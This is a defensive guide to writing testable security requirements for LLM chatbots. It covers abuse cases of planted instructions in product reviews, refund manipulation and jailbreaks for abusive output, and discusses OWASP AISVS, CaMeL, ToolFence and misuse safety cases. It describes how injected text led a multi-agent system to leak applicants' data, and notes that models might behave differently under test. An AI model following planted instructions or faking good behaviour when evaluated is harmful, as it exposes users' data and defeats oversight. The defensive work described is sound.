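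Security updates complicate this rule because they also change the configuration. If the shop had to finish every jailbreak test before installing an update, it might leave a flaw rated 9.8 open for days. It would be better to allow urgent fixes immediately, set a deadline for the new tests, and switch off the refund function until those tests pass.

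## Writing an abuse case as a testable requirement

Before testing a product against an abuse case, the team has to decide which behaviour counts as abuse and what evidence would show that the product prevents it. These two decisions are easy to conflate. For example, the requirement "the filter must block 99% of abusive messages" specifies the evidence but doesn't define abuse, so two testers may disagree about which messages are abusive and get different percentages from the same filter.

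### Four categories of cyber use

In July 2026, alongside the worldwide return of its model Claude Fable 5, the AI developer Anthropic published a detailed account of where the model's classifiers draw the line between acceptable and dangerous cybersecurity requests. The line is hard to draw because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A bank looking for flaws in its own software may send the same words as a criminal looking for those flaws.

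| Category | Examples | Why Anthropic puts them there | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | They help attackers far more than defenders, are overtly criminal or contribute to very serious harm | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | They are harmful or legitimate depending on who does them and with what authorisation | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
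| Low-risk dual use | Listing publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | People use them more for defence than for attack | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | They offer little or no chance of abuse | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Some prohibited activities have legitimate uses. For example, defenders regularly practise evading detection, but Anthropic prohibits help with it because the potential harm is high and real attackers do it often. A team that makes a similar choice should record the legitimate use it is blocking, so that testers don't later report the refusal as a bug.

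The high-risk category depends on facts that are not in the message. A classifier cannot determine from a request to break into a server whether the sender has a contract with the server's owner. If Anthropic later finds a good way to verify penetration testers, the same request could be allowed instead of blocked. A requirement for this kind of behaviour therefore has to specify both the request and the information the system has about the user.

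Some boundaries also depend on what other models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help find software flaws that other widely available models can find, because this helps defenders more than attackers. It wants to block the discovery of flaws that only Fable 5 could reliably find. To test this, the team has to choose other models and try them on the same flaw. The expected result may change when a competitor releases a better model, so each test needs a review date.

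The cybersecurity classifiers don't cover captcha solving, cheating in games, or scams that involve no malware. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these topics and considers others harmless. A tester who gets Fable 5 to write a fraudulent e-mail may have found a failure, but not in the cybersecurity classifiers. The requirement should name the safeguard it applies to, so that the report goes to the right team.

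### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it does not consider abusive. In simplified form, a classifier gives a request *x* a score *s*(*x*) for how dangerous it looks, and blocks the request if

*s*(*x*) ≥ *t*

for some threshold *t*. Lowering *t* catches more dangerous requests, but it also stops more harmless ones that happen to look similar. Anthropic calls this band of benign and low-risk requests the "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

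The definition of abuse differs from the rule for blocking. Anthropic doesn't object to researchers testing encryption protocols, but its classifier may block them. If a requirement treated everything blocked as abuse, testers would count blocking those researchers as a success. The team needs to write down what it considers abuse, what else it is prepared to block, and how much of that extra blocking it will tolerate. Testers can check the last of these by measuring over-refusal. "A large fraction" is a fair description for the public, but it is too vague for a tester to pass or fail a product on.

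A margin makes sense where a safeguard relies on an estimate. In case C at the kettle shop, where a visitor gets the chatbot to write abuse, the output filter has to estimate whether a reply is insulting, and some harmless jokes will look insulting. In case B, the shop's database already records whom each order belongs to, so the code can block exactly the orders that don't belong to the person in the chat.

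### Whether a leaked system prompt is abuse

Anthropic and OWASP differ on one common kind of jailbreak, in which someone gets a model to reveal its system prompt. Anthropic's post, which also proposes a severity scale for jailbreaks, puts this kind entirely out of scope. Anthropic says these techniques are not cybersecurity risks and that it does not intend to prevent them, and it publishes Claude's system prompts itself.

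OWASP ranks hidden context exposure eighth on its 2026 list, chiefly because it makes other attacks easier. For example, Invicti explains that leaked tool descriptions give an attacker more ways to exploit excessive agency. A password in the context is itself a disclosure of sensitive information. SecureFlag, a training company, also counts reference text that the application retrieves as hidden context in its guide to the risk, *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*.

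The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic is describing its own prompts, which are already public, while OWASP is advising anyone who builds on a language model, including people who have put a password in the prompt. OWASP advises them to treat nothing in the context as secret. A company that followed this advice completely could publish its instructions, as Anthropic does, but a shop could not publish everything its server retrieves, because that includes customers' order records. If one of those records reaches the wrong customer, the leak is case B, whether or not the shop considers its system prompt secret.

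"The chatbot must never reveal its instructions" would be a poor requirement for the kettle shop. Testers would have to recognise every paraphrase and translation of the instructions, and a failure might harm nobody. Testing the conditions that make a leak harmless is more useful. A programmer can search the assembled context for credentials and other customers' data. The shop can also give its testers the full instructions and tool descriptions before they try the other abuse cases. If an attack works only for testers who have read this material, one of the safeguards depends on secrecy.

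That leaves text that is merely embarrassing, such as an instruction to talk customers out of refunds. The cheapest remedy is to delete it.

### OWASP's verification standard

Once a team has defined the abuse, it needs to write a requirement that somebody can check. Version 1.0 of OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS), released in 2026, contains 191 such requirements. Its 12 chapters range from training data to monitoring and include input validation, access control, AI agents and adversarial robustness. OWASP based AISVS on an older standard for web applications, which a chatbot team will also need because AISVS leaves out general security issues such as SQL injection.

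Each requirement begins with "Verify that". The phrase is addressed to the person who will do the checking, which makes it harder to write something like "the chatbot must resist jailbreaks" without noticing that nobody could verify it. Each requirement also has one of three levels:

- Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, including internal tools.
- Level 2 is for systems that deal with customers, handle personal data or make consequential decisions.
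- Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other systems that have to withstand sophisticated attacks.

OWASP suggests that most production systems aim for at least Level 2, and the kettle shop's chatbot belongs there because it talks to customers and can read their orders.

A typical requirement from version 1.0 reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An agent here is an AI system that acts through tools, and its credentials are the keys that identify it to other software. The requirement's full identifier is v1.0-C9.4.3, which gives the version, chapter, section and requirement number. OWASP recommends including the version because the numbers can change between releases. For example, *付録 D*, an appendix to a March 2026 draft, lists credential rotation under 9.4.4, so a ticket that copied only that number from the draft would now direct developers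 to the wrong place.

The content of AISVS has changed much more than its numbering. For a talk on 25 June 2026, OWASP (2026) still described it as having more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters. A company that asks a supplier to "comply with AISVS" should therefore name version 1.0. OWASP locks each release's folder and makes later changes in a new one, so the supplier and the customer can at least be sure they are reading the same text.

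AISVS supplies controls and leaves the choice of threats to the people using it. OWASP says it is not a risk management framework. The accompanying wiki lists the attacks each requirement defends against, the steps and evidence for checking it, and known gaps. A team has to write its own abuse case before it can use the wiki to connect that case to a requirement.

### How testable the requirements are

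The requirement on credentials is easy to test. An auditor compares the schedule with the records of key changes. But the shop sets the schedule, so changing the keys once every ten years would satisfy the wording. A team that adopts the requirement has to add its own interval and a reason for it.

Requirements about injection are harder to test. Beard, a consultant at the assurance company LRQA, writes in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a summary for security managers, that the final version of AISVS includes screening tool responses for indirect prompt injection before they enter the model's context. This applies to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. An auditor can confirm that the screen exists and that every tool response passes through it, but a screen that never caught anything would also pass that check. To test whether the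 screen works, someone has to choose a set of planted instructions and decide how many it may miss.

Beard also lists human approval for high-impact actions, authorisation when an agent acts, and a way to shut the agent down. These controls are much easier to test because they concern ordinary software. If the shop requires a person to approve refunds above £50, a tester can request a £51 refund and check whether it is paid without approval.

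The March 2026 draft of OWASP's robustness chapter, *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, illustrates problems that any team will meet when writing requirements about jailbreaks. It should not go into a contract, because the standard shrank so much afterwards. One Level 1 requirement was for a test suite, including jailbreak attempts, to be "version-controlled and run on every model update or release". An auditor can check this in a few minutes, but the requirement sets no pass mark, so a team could fail every test and still comply. The trigger is also too narrow, since a new chat template or temperature can change the results without any model update.

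A Level 2 requirement in the draft called for an automatic evaluator that measures the rate of harmful content and "flags regressions beyond a defined threshold". This tests a result, but only relative to earlier releases, so a chatbot that was bad at its first release and stayed equally bad would never trigger the flag. The team also needs an absolute limit on the rate of harmful content.

At Level 3, the draft required testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat the particular defences in use, to confirm "no measurable robustness loss across releases". Whether a loss is measurable depends on the size of the test. Suppose testers make 200 attempts against each release, and two succeed against the old release and six against the new one. The success rate has tripled, but a difference of four successes could easily be chance, so the new release might pass. The requirement is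 easier to meet with a small test, so it gives testers the wrong incentive.

For agents, the draft called for a security review of risky actions before an agent carries them out, and for assurance that the review "cannot be overridden or bypassed through prompt injection". It allowed the reviewer to be a second model or a rule-based checker. If the reviewer is a model that reads the conversation, nobody can show that no text will ever override it, because that model, like the agent's, has no firm boundary between instructions and data. If the reviewer is a few lines of code that compare the refund with the order and the returns policy, and never read the conversation, a programmer can show this by inspecting the code. Because the requirement is testable only with the second design, a requirement's wording and the choice of safeguard are worth considering together.

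### The AI Act and ETSI's standard

European law has so far added little detail to these requirements. According to the compliance site Standard Intelligence, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against cyberattacks, including attacks that only AI systems face. This duty does not apply yet. In mid-2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, and on 29 June EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate.

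The kettle shop's chatbot is probably not high-risk, but the recruiter's CV-scoring model probably is, because Annex III covers recruitment. A hidden instruction in a candidate's CV will therefore become a legal problem for the provider of such a system, as well as a practical one.

The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows harmonised standards, which the EU publishes in its Official Journal. A provider might expect these standards to contain a testable version of Article 15. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had finished only one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. The extra time helps a team writing security requirements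 only if the missing standards are ready before the new dates.

ETSI (2026), the European standards organisation, announced EN 304 223 in January as a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, and named indirect prompt injection among the risks behind it. The standard sets out 13 principles across five stages, from design to end of life. UKAuthority's report on the preceding 2025 specification lists evaluating threats, protecting assets and enabling human responsibility for AI systems among the principles. An abuse-case model would be reasonable evidence that a team had evaluated its threats.

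EN 304 223 is in force as a standard, but EVS (2025), the Estonian standards catalogue, does not link it to any directive or regulation. Only one harmonised standard had been published by October, and it was a different one, so following EN 304 223 gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The September 2025 draft listed in iTeh's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) is 16 pages long, which leaves little room for test procedures. A customer can still write the standard into a contract, but both sides would then have to agree what counts as evidence for each principle.

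### Requirements for case B

In case B, somebody plants instructions in a product review, and the chatbot reveals one customer's order to another. The team first has to decide which requests for order information are abusive, and Anthropic's four categories transfer quite well. A customer asking about their own order is benign use. Someone who asks whether their sister has sent the kettle she promised is usually telling the truth, but might be a former partner looking for an address, so this is low-risk dual use. Staff routinely look up strangers' orders, which is legitimate because they are authorised to, but the customer chat cannot check that authorisation. Nobody has a good reason to ask the customer chat for a list of recent buyers.

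Suppose the shop decides that the chatbot may release an order only to the account that placed it. This blocks the question about the sister's kettle, at little cost, because the recipient can ask the sister. Staff get a separate tool with its own login. The rule applies wherever the request came from, so it covers a planted review as well as a nosy customer. The team can then write its requirements in OWASP's form:

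| | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| B1: access | Verify that the server and the order lookup release an order only to the account that placed it, whatever the model requests | Direct calls from test accounts, without the model |
| B2: access | Verify that the lookup gives the same response for another customer's order as for an order that does not exist | A comparison of the two responses |
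| B3: output | Verify that the server inserts order details into replies itself, and blocks order numbers and addresses from any other source | Draft replies into which testers have put a stranger's details |
| B4: logging | Verify that staff can trace a reply to the reviews, orders and tool requests behind it | A timed exercise using only the logs |
| B5: logging | Verify that a request for another customer's order raises an alert | A test request, and the time until somebody sees the alert |

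None of these requires the model to ignore instructions in reviews. The shop should still train or instruct the model to ignore them, and measure how often it does, but the address should stay private even when the model follows one.

**Access.** For every order *o* and every logged-in session *s*, B1 requires that

Released(*o*, *s*) ⇒ Owner(*o*) = Account(*s*)

The lookup must take the account from the login and never from the model, because a planted review can influence any value the model supplies. The server needs the same restriction when it adds an order record to the context before the model runs. A team that secured only the tool would miss the server's lookup.

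With 20 test accounts that have five orders each, a tester can look up every order from every account in 2,000 calls. The lookup should return the order in the 100 calls where the account owns it, and nothing in the other 1,900. Testing the 100 permitted calls matters as much as testing the rest, because a lookup that refused every request would keep every address private but be useless. The tester should also try all 100 orders without logging in.

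An attacker cannot affect B1 by trying more often or writing better, because the check never reads their text. The requirement therefore applies to every actor from an anonymous visitor up to a customer who can post reviews. An employee who can edit the lookup's code is not covered and needs a separate case. The test result remains valid when the supplier updates the model, because the model is not part of the test. A change to the lookup or the login system requires a new test.

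B2 prevents a smaller leak. If the lookup returned "that order belongs to someone else", a visitor could learn which order numbers are real. The party website that revealed who had registered had a similar flaw. The harm is slight for a shop selling kettles, but it would be more serious for a pharmacy.

Outputs need to be checked even when access control is in place, because a fault in the inference engine can put one customer's result into another's reply after a correct lookup. RAND, a US research organisation, lists checking model outputs for sensitive information as a security control. OWASP advises defining the output format and using ordinary code to validate the output, according to SC Media.

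For the kettle shop, this could mean that the model never writes an address, only a placeholder that the server fills in from the logged-in customer's record. If the engine then delivers a reply to the wrong person, the server fills in that person's own address, which is confusing but harmless. The server also scans the rest of the reply for anything shaped like an order number or an address, and holds it back unless it matches the customer's records.

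The requirement should state the scan's limits. The scan will miss a stranger's purchase described in ordinary words, such as a remark that somebody in the next street bought a blue kettle. It will also block some legitimate replies, such as one that gives the address for returns. The shop can exempt its own addresses from the scan, and the testers should include them in the test. Since the model's phrasing affects how well the scan works, B3 needs retesting whenever the model or its settings change.

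**Logging.** The logs have to connect a reply to a review that somebody may have posted months earlier. OWASP recommends recording the input and any warnings it triggered, the model version and any processing errors, and the output and any filtering. For case B, the shop also needs to record the identifier of each review in the context, the reviewer's account, and every order the model requested, including requests the lookup refused.

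OWASP describes a way to detect tampering with a record. The system hashes the input, output and processing details, then signs the hash. If someone later edits the record, its hash no longer matches the signed one.

B4 specifies a result because a system could meet the requirement "The system keeps logs" with useless logs. One member of staff puts a harmless, marked review into a test copy of the shop. Another, who doesn't know which review it is, receives one reply that it influenced. Using only the logs, the second person has an hour to find the review, the account that posted it and every other conversation that included it. The one-hour limit is arbitrary, like McDermott and Fox's 24 hours, but the shop can debate and change it.

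B5 makes use of the refusals. An honest customer may mistype an order number, but a model that requests a stranger's order when the customer asked about descaling has probably followed text it should have ignored. The shop can also create a decoy order that belongs to nobody. OWASP counts access to a decoy with no legitimate use as a warning sign, and a request for the decoy order would have few innocent explanations.

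The logs will contain customers' messages and order details, so a careless logging requirement can create a second way for case B to happen. Storing order numbers instead of addresses reduces the damage from a leak, and the shop should restrict who can read the logs. If the shop deletes the logs after 30 days but leaves reviews online for years, staff may find a planted review and have no record of most of the conversations it reached. The shop could keep the full text for 30 days and the review and conversation identifiers for as long as the review stays online, if its legal and contractual duties allow.

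## Checking the requirement in the design

A team can check many of its requirements before it has a working chatbot. It uses McDermott and Fox's refutation, which means arguing from the design that the stated actor cannot complete the abuse case. Any case the team fails to refute remains a residual risk.

Some refutations depend on the actor. The 40-bit key, for example, might stop the Script Kiddie but not the Nazgul. It has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. The Script Kiddie has 24 hours, so trying them all would require testing about 12.7 million keys a second. The Nazgul has 90 days, so it needs to test only about 140,000 a second, and it has the budget for more computers. In 1999 the faster rate was hard for one home computer to reach. A single modern graphics card can exceed it, so the argument that a 40-bit key stops the Script Kiddie would fail today.

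Other refutations rest on a property of the design and apply to every actor. In McDermott and Fox's teaching lab, neither an editor nor a debugger can open the exercises if the session lacks permission. McDermott and Fox would support this argument with tests showing that every exercise has the right permissions and every password is strong. The tests only have to cover the conditions the argument depends on, which is much less work than trying every attack on the editor.

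McDermott and Fox grade a refutation by its strength. An informal read through the code gives less assurance than a mathematical proof, and the team can spend more effort on the cases that matter most. *Abuse-Case-Based Assurance Arguments* (McDermott, 2001) extends the method to produce an explicit assurance argument, a written case for trusting the software. Projects without security experts can use it. McDermott expects them to get less assurance than from traditional methods, but arguably better results than if they considered security ad hoc.

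In *Design Assurance Arguments for Intrusion Tolerance*, Dawson, Levy and colleagues describe a similar argument that runs from the abstract architecture down to operational details. For a chatbot, those details include who can edit the refund policy. Writing the argument down lets somebody else challenge it. The table does this for four arguments a team might offer against case A, in which a customer talks the kettle shop's chatbot into a refund outside policy.

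| Why the customer cannot get the refund | What the argument depends on | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer instructions tell the chatbot to follow the policy | The model obeying them every time | One persuasive message |
| A filter stops known manipulations, and the customer gives up after an evening | The customer's time and skill | A new technique, or a more patient customer |
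| A member of staff approves every refund | The reviewer's attention and information | A tired reviewer, or a misleading summary from the model |
| The refund function checks the order against the policy | The function's code and the order records | A bug, or a false record |

### Case A with the attacker in the model's place

A team can turn OWASP's advice to plan for a failed instruction boundary into a design check by replacing the model with the attacker on its data-flow diagram. The team then assumes the attacker can see everything in the model's context and send any request to the model's tools. If the abuse case still fails, the design prevents it without relying on the model. This assumes much more control than most manipulation gives an attacker, but the team doesn't have to argue about which jailbreaks would work.

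In a weak design for the kettle shop, the model sends the refund function an order number and an amount, and the function pays. An attacker in the model's place could take whatever they liked. Suppose instead that the model may send only an order number. The function takes the account from the login, the price from the order record and the destination from the original payment. For every order *o* and session *s*, it enforces

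Paid(*o*, *s*) ⇒ Owner(*o*) = Account(*s*) ∧ Returned(*o*) ∧ Age(*o*) ≤ 30 days ∧ ¬Refunded(*o*)

where the warehouse records a return by scanning the kettle. An attacker who controls the model completely can now obtain only refunds that the account's owner was already due. Persuading the model gains the customer nothing. The argument never mentions the customer's skill or spare time, so it also covers a far more capable actor, short of one who breaks into the shop's servers. A planted review could at worst trigger a refund for an honest customer who had returned a kettle and wanted a replacement.

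The formula still leaves some work for the team. If two requests arrive at the same moment, both might pass the check that the order has not been refunded, so the function has to record the refund before it pays. Customers could send back a box with a brick in it before the chatbot existed, and catching that is still the warehouse's job. A claim that a kettle arrived broken is harder to check. If the policy allows a refund without a return, the order record cannot show whether the customer is telling the truth, so the shop has to require the return or accept some fraud.

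The model can also tell a customer that a refund is on its way when it isn't. The one-dollar Tahoe was a promise of this kind, made without a tool. The server should therefore write every refund confirmation itself, using the function's result.

The main drawback of this design is that it cannot make exceptions. Shop staff sometimes refund a kettle on day 31 because the customer was in hospital, but the function cannot do this. If the shop sends such requests to a person, that person should see the order record and the customer's own words, not just a summary that a manipulated model may have written. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, so the shop should keep the number of these requests small.

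### Designs that contain a deceived model

The shop can write its refund policy as code, but an assistant that reads e-mail, searches files and sends messages is harder to contain, because whether a message should go to an address depends on what the user asked for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a general rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow the rule to different degrees.

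| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Make it pick the wrong action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misfiled |
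| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text and has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model produces |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | Corrupt the data passing through the program |
| Context-minimization | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

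CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known code-then-execute design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program to carry out the request. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes any untrusted text. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can block a tool call that breaks a security policy, such as one that would e-mail private data to somebody with no right to read it. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a new one.

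If a customer asks what reviewers think of a kettle's lid, the privileged model writes a program that fetches the reviews, has the quarantined model summarise them, and shows the summary. A planted review can spoil the summary, but it cannot add an order lookup, so the path in case B is closed for this request.

CaMeL does much less against case A, because its privileged model treats the user's request as trusted and in case A the user is the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise point out that plan-then-execute doesn't stop injections in the user's own message. A team that adopted CaMeL but left the refund function unprotected would defend customers against strangers, but customers could still attack the shop through that function.

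Peters-Gill and colleagues also show that refuting a case for each component separately may not refute it for the whole system. They built a system in which one CaMeL agent coordinated two others, one that read a database and one that sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Text planted in the database did not change the programs of the coordinator or the database agent, as CaMeL is designed to ensure. But the coordinator put the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated all of them as coming from a trusted user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output.

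### What containment costs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness for each design but don't measure it. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured it for CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks, using five models. Task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. Better models seem to write better programs in advance, so the loss may continue to shrink.

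The security gain also depends on the model. On a separate set of 949 attacks per model, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with it and zero with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from this that CaMeL is unnecessary for that model, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in a large trial. CaMeL has the advantage that its security argument doesn't depend on which attacks were tested.

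In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) report greater drawbacks for CaMeL and offer an alternative with smaller ones. ToolFence turns the user's request into a list of permitted tools, where their inputs may come from, and how often the model may use them. Ordinary code checks each tool call against the list. If the list seems to omit a legitimate step, a separate model can add it. The table gives their results for the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office, banking and travel tasks, and on AgentLAB, where attackers spread their instructions over several records.

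| | Tasks completed without attacks, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, AgentLAB | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.3% | 21.2% | 76.3% | 1× |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0% | 35.2% | 12.95× |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0% | 29.4% | 1.63× |

The comparison comes from ToolFence's own designers, and a team with a stronger model would probably lose less with CaMeL. The AgentLAB column is the more useful warning, because both designs let through about a third of the attacks there even though they stopped every attack on another benchmark. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can make a harmful step look necessary to the work, and the reviewing model may then grant it too broad a permission.

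In a smaller test of its permissions, ToolFence allowed five of 285 unauthorised actions. All five came from one task in which the attacker's account number was in the user's own request. No check on where a value came from can catch that, which is also why CaMeL does little against case A.

The drawbacks are greatest where a model has to look before it can decide what to do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model cannot see the screen, so it has to prepare for cookie banners, failed clicks and anything else that might appear. Its programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 on AgentDojo, and about half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran. At best, the system kept 57% of a frontier model's performance. Attackers could still use a fake cookie banner to steer the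 agent into a branch that the plan already contained.

The kettle shop probably doesn't need any of this yet. Its chatbot has two tools, and a few lines of code can guard each with almost no slowdown. CaMeL or ToolFence becomes worth considering if the shop lets the chatbot send e-mail or browse suppliers' websites.

### When the text itself is the harm

In case C, a visitor wants the chatbot to write something abusive. The shop built the chatbot to write replies, so an attacker in the model's place could type the insult as a reply. CaMeL would deliver it, because showing the customer an answer is part of the authorised program.

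Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss this problem, which they call a "screenshot attack", for a furniture retailer's support chatbot, and cite the Watsonville Tahoe. One option is a classifier that rejects messages unrelated to furniture. It has to accept or reject the whole message, which may contain several requests, and a request to insult somebody's sofa would still count as on topic. Another option is to remove the customer's message before the model writes the reply. The model then receives a database query and its result, so a request for abuse reaches it only if some of the request survives in the query. The replies also become less responsive, since the model no longer has the customer's message.

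In their example of a chatbot for medication leaflets, the wording of a reply can itself be an offence. Depending on the country, the law may forbid such a chatbot to give medical advice or mention competitors. They suggest having the model find the relevant passages and showing the user only those, so that every word comes from the leaflet. A user can still manipulate the search to leave out a warning, in which case the passages shown are accurate but can mislead.

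The kettle shop could do the same for refunds and deliveries by having the model choose among replies that staff have written. This refutes case C for those topics, because none of those replies is an insult, but it would also turn much of the chatbot into a menu. If the shop wants free conversation about its products, it has to rely on the model's training and an output filter, and argue that getting past them takes more effort than visitors will make. To support that argument, the shop needs evidence about attackers as well as the design.

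### A safety case for misuse safeguards

AI developers face a more serious version of case C when a model could give dangerous technical help. Some propose to justify releasing such a model with a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The paper distinguishes arguments that the model is incapable of the harm from arguments that safeguards prevent it. Almost any chatbot can write an insult, so the kettle shop could only use an argument about safeguards.

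Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out such an argument for an imaginary developer. The actor is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause some large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm per year. In slightly condensed form, the added harm is

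*U* = *aD* ∫ [*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*) − *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful attempt. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The two *p*s are the chances of success after time *t*, one with the safeguarded assistant and one with no assistant. Clymer and colleagues call this an uplift model.

Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day and a red team finds that evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes time *E*(*r*), then

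*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*)

where *p*ₚᵣₑ is the chance of success with an unprotected assistant. Suppose a novice needs 40 answers and makes two requests a day. Without safeguards this takes 20 days. If evasion adds 30 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 50 as they would otherwise have had on day 20, and many people will have given up by then.

The argument depends on the premises below. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge some of its possible weaknesses, including harms that happen quickly, the difficulty of choosing representative requests and the uncertain numbers in the uplift model.

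| Premise | Evidence offered | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant could raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' assessment of capability tests | A route that nobody tested |
| The developer corrects the problem within a month of seeing the risk rise | Written policies | Some harms take only days |
| The test requests represent what novices would ask | Expert judgement | There may be many ways to cause the harm |
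| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than the live ones, apart from bans | The test differs only in patching jailbreaks more often, after every three successful requests | Some novices may benefit from more than three answers a day |
| The red team is more able than the novices, and as well equipped and motivated | Hiring for skill, large bonuses, no shares in the company | One of many users may find what a small team missed |
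| The model behaves the same in tests as in use | Models seem unable to fake good behaviour reliably | Newer models may be able to |
| The estimate of time lost to account bans is cautious | A separate red team, with experts allowing for illegal methods | Nobody can test the illegal methods |
| The uplift model does not understate the current risk | Expert judgement | Its numbers are very uncertain |
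| It also covers the next month if every safeguard suddenly fails | Expert judgement of a simulation | News of a jailbreak may attract more attempts |
| The resulting estimate is below the limit | The uplift model's output | Any error in the model carries over |
| The safeguards stay in place | Written policies; no outsider seems both able and motivated to remove them | Somebody may steal the model |

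The weakest premise is probably that the uplift model doesn't understate the risk. The only evidence for it is expert judgement about quantities that are very hard to measure, such as how many novices would try and how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues call the model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". A developer can choose pessimistic values for its parameters, but Clymer and colleagues point out that too much caution produces false alarms and burdens companies unnecessarily. The choice of test requests also rests on expert judgement, but a developer can improve the set by adding more.

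Other premises depend on the same guesses. In one simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appears, so responding within a month seems quick enough. But the three months come from example values, and different values could shorten the delay. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, which looks optimistic because a working jailbreak gives people a reason to try.

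The method transfers badly to case C. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to justify where a few requests can do significant harm, and a visitor can harm the kettle shop with a screenshot of one abusive reply, which may spread across the internet before the shop responds. McDermott and Fox would have the customer who commissioned the software choose between changing its function and accepting the residual risk of an unrefuted abuse case. Here, the shop's owner would choose between staff-written replies that never insult anyone and a chatbot that talks freely about kettles but occasionally embarrasses the shop.

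## Test suites and what a pass rate shows

Suppose the owner chooses the chatbot that talks freely about kettles. The team then cannot refute case C from the design, so it has to test how often a visitor can get an abusive reply. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that produce the prohibited result. This rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers try and who judges whether they succeeded.

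### A test run for case C

The testers start with the abuse case and write requests that its actor, a visitor who may not have logged in, might make. They include examples from each class of jailbreak the team has decided to cover. They send these requests to a copy of the live chatbot with the same configuration. A test of the model alone would leave out the output filter, which might catch an insult the model writes. The starter kit for LLM applications from IMDA, Singapore's government agency for digital industries, covers both output testing and component testing. The shop could use both, because separate tests of the model and the filter would show which one to fix.

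The testers send each request several times because the engine chooses tokens partly at random. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit*, an article by the security consultancy NVISO, points out that many different replies to the same message can be acceptable. The testers therefore cannot compare each reply with a single correct answer, as they would for a price calculation, and a person or another model has to judge it against the shop's definition of abuse.

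Before the run, the team sets a pass mark, such as 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. It repeats the test after every change to the configuration.

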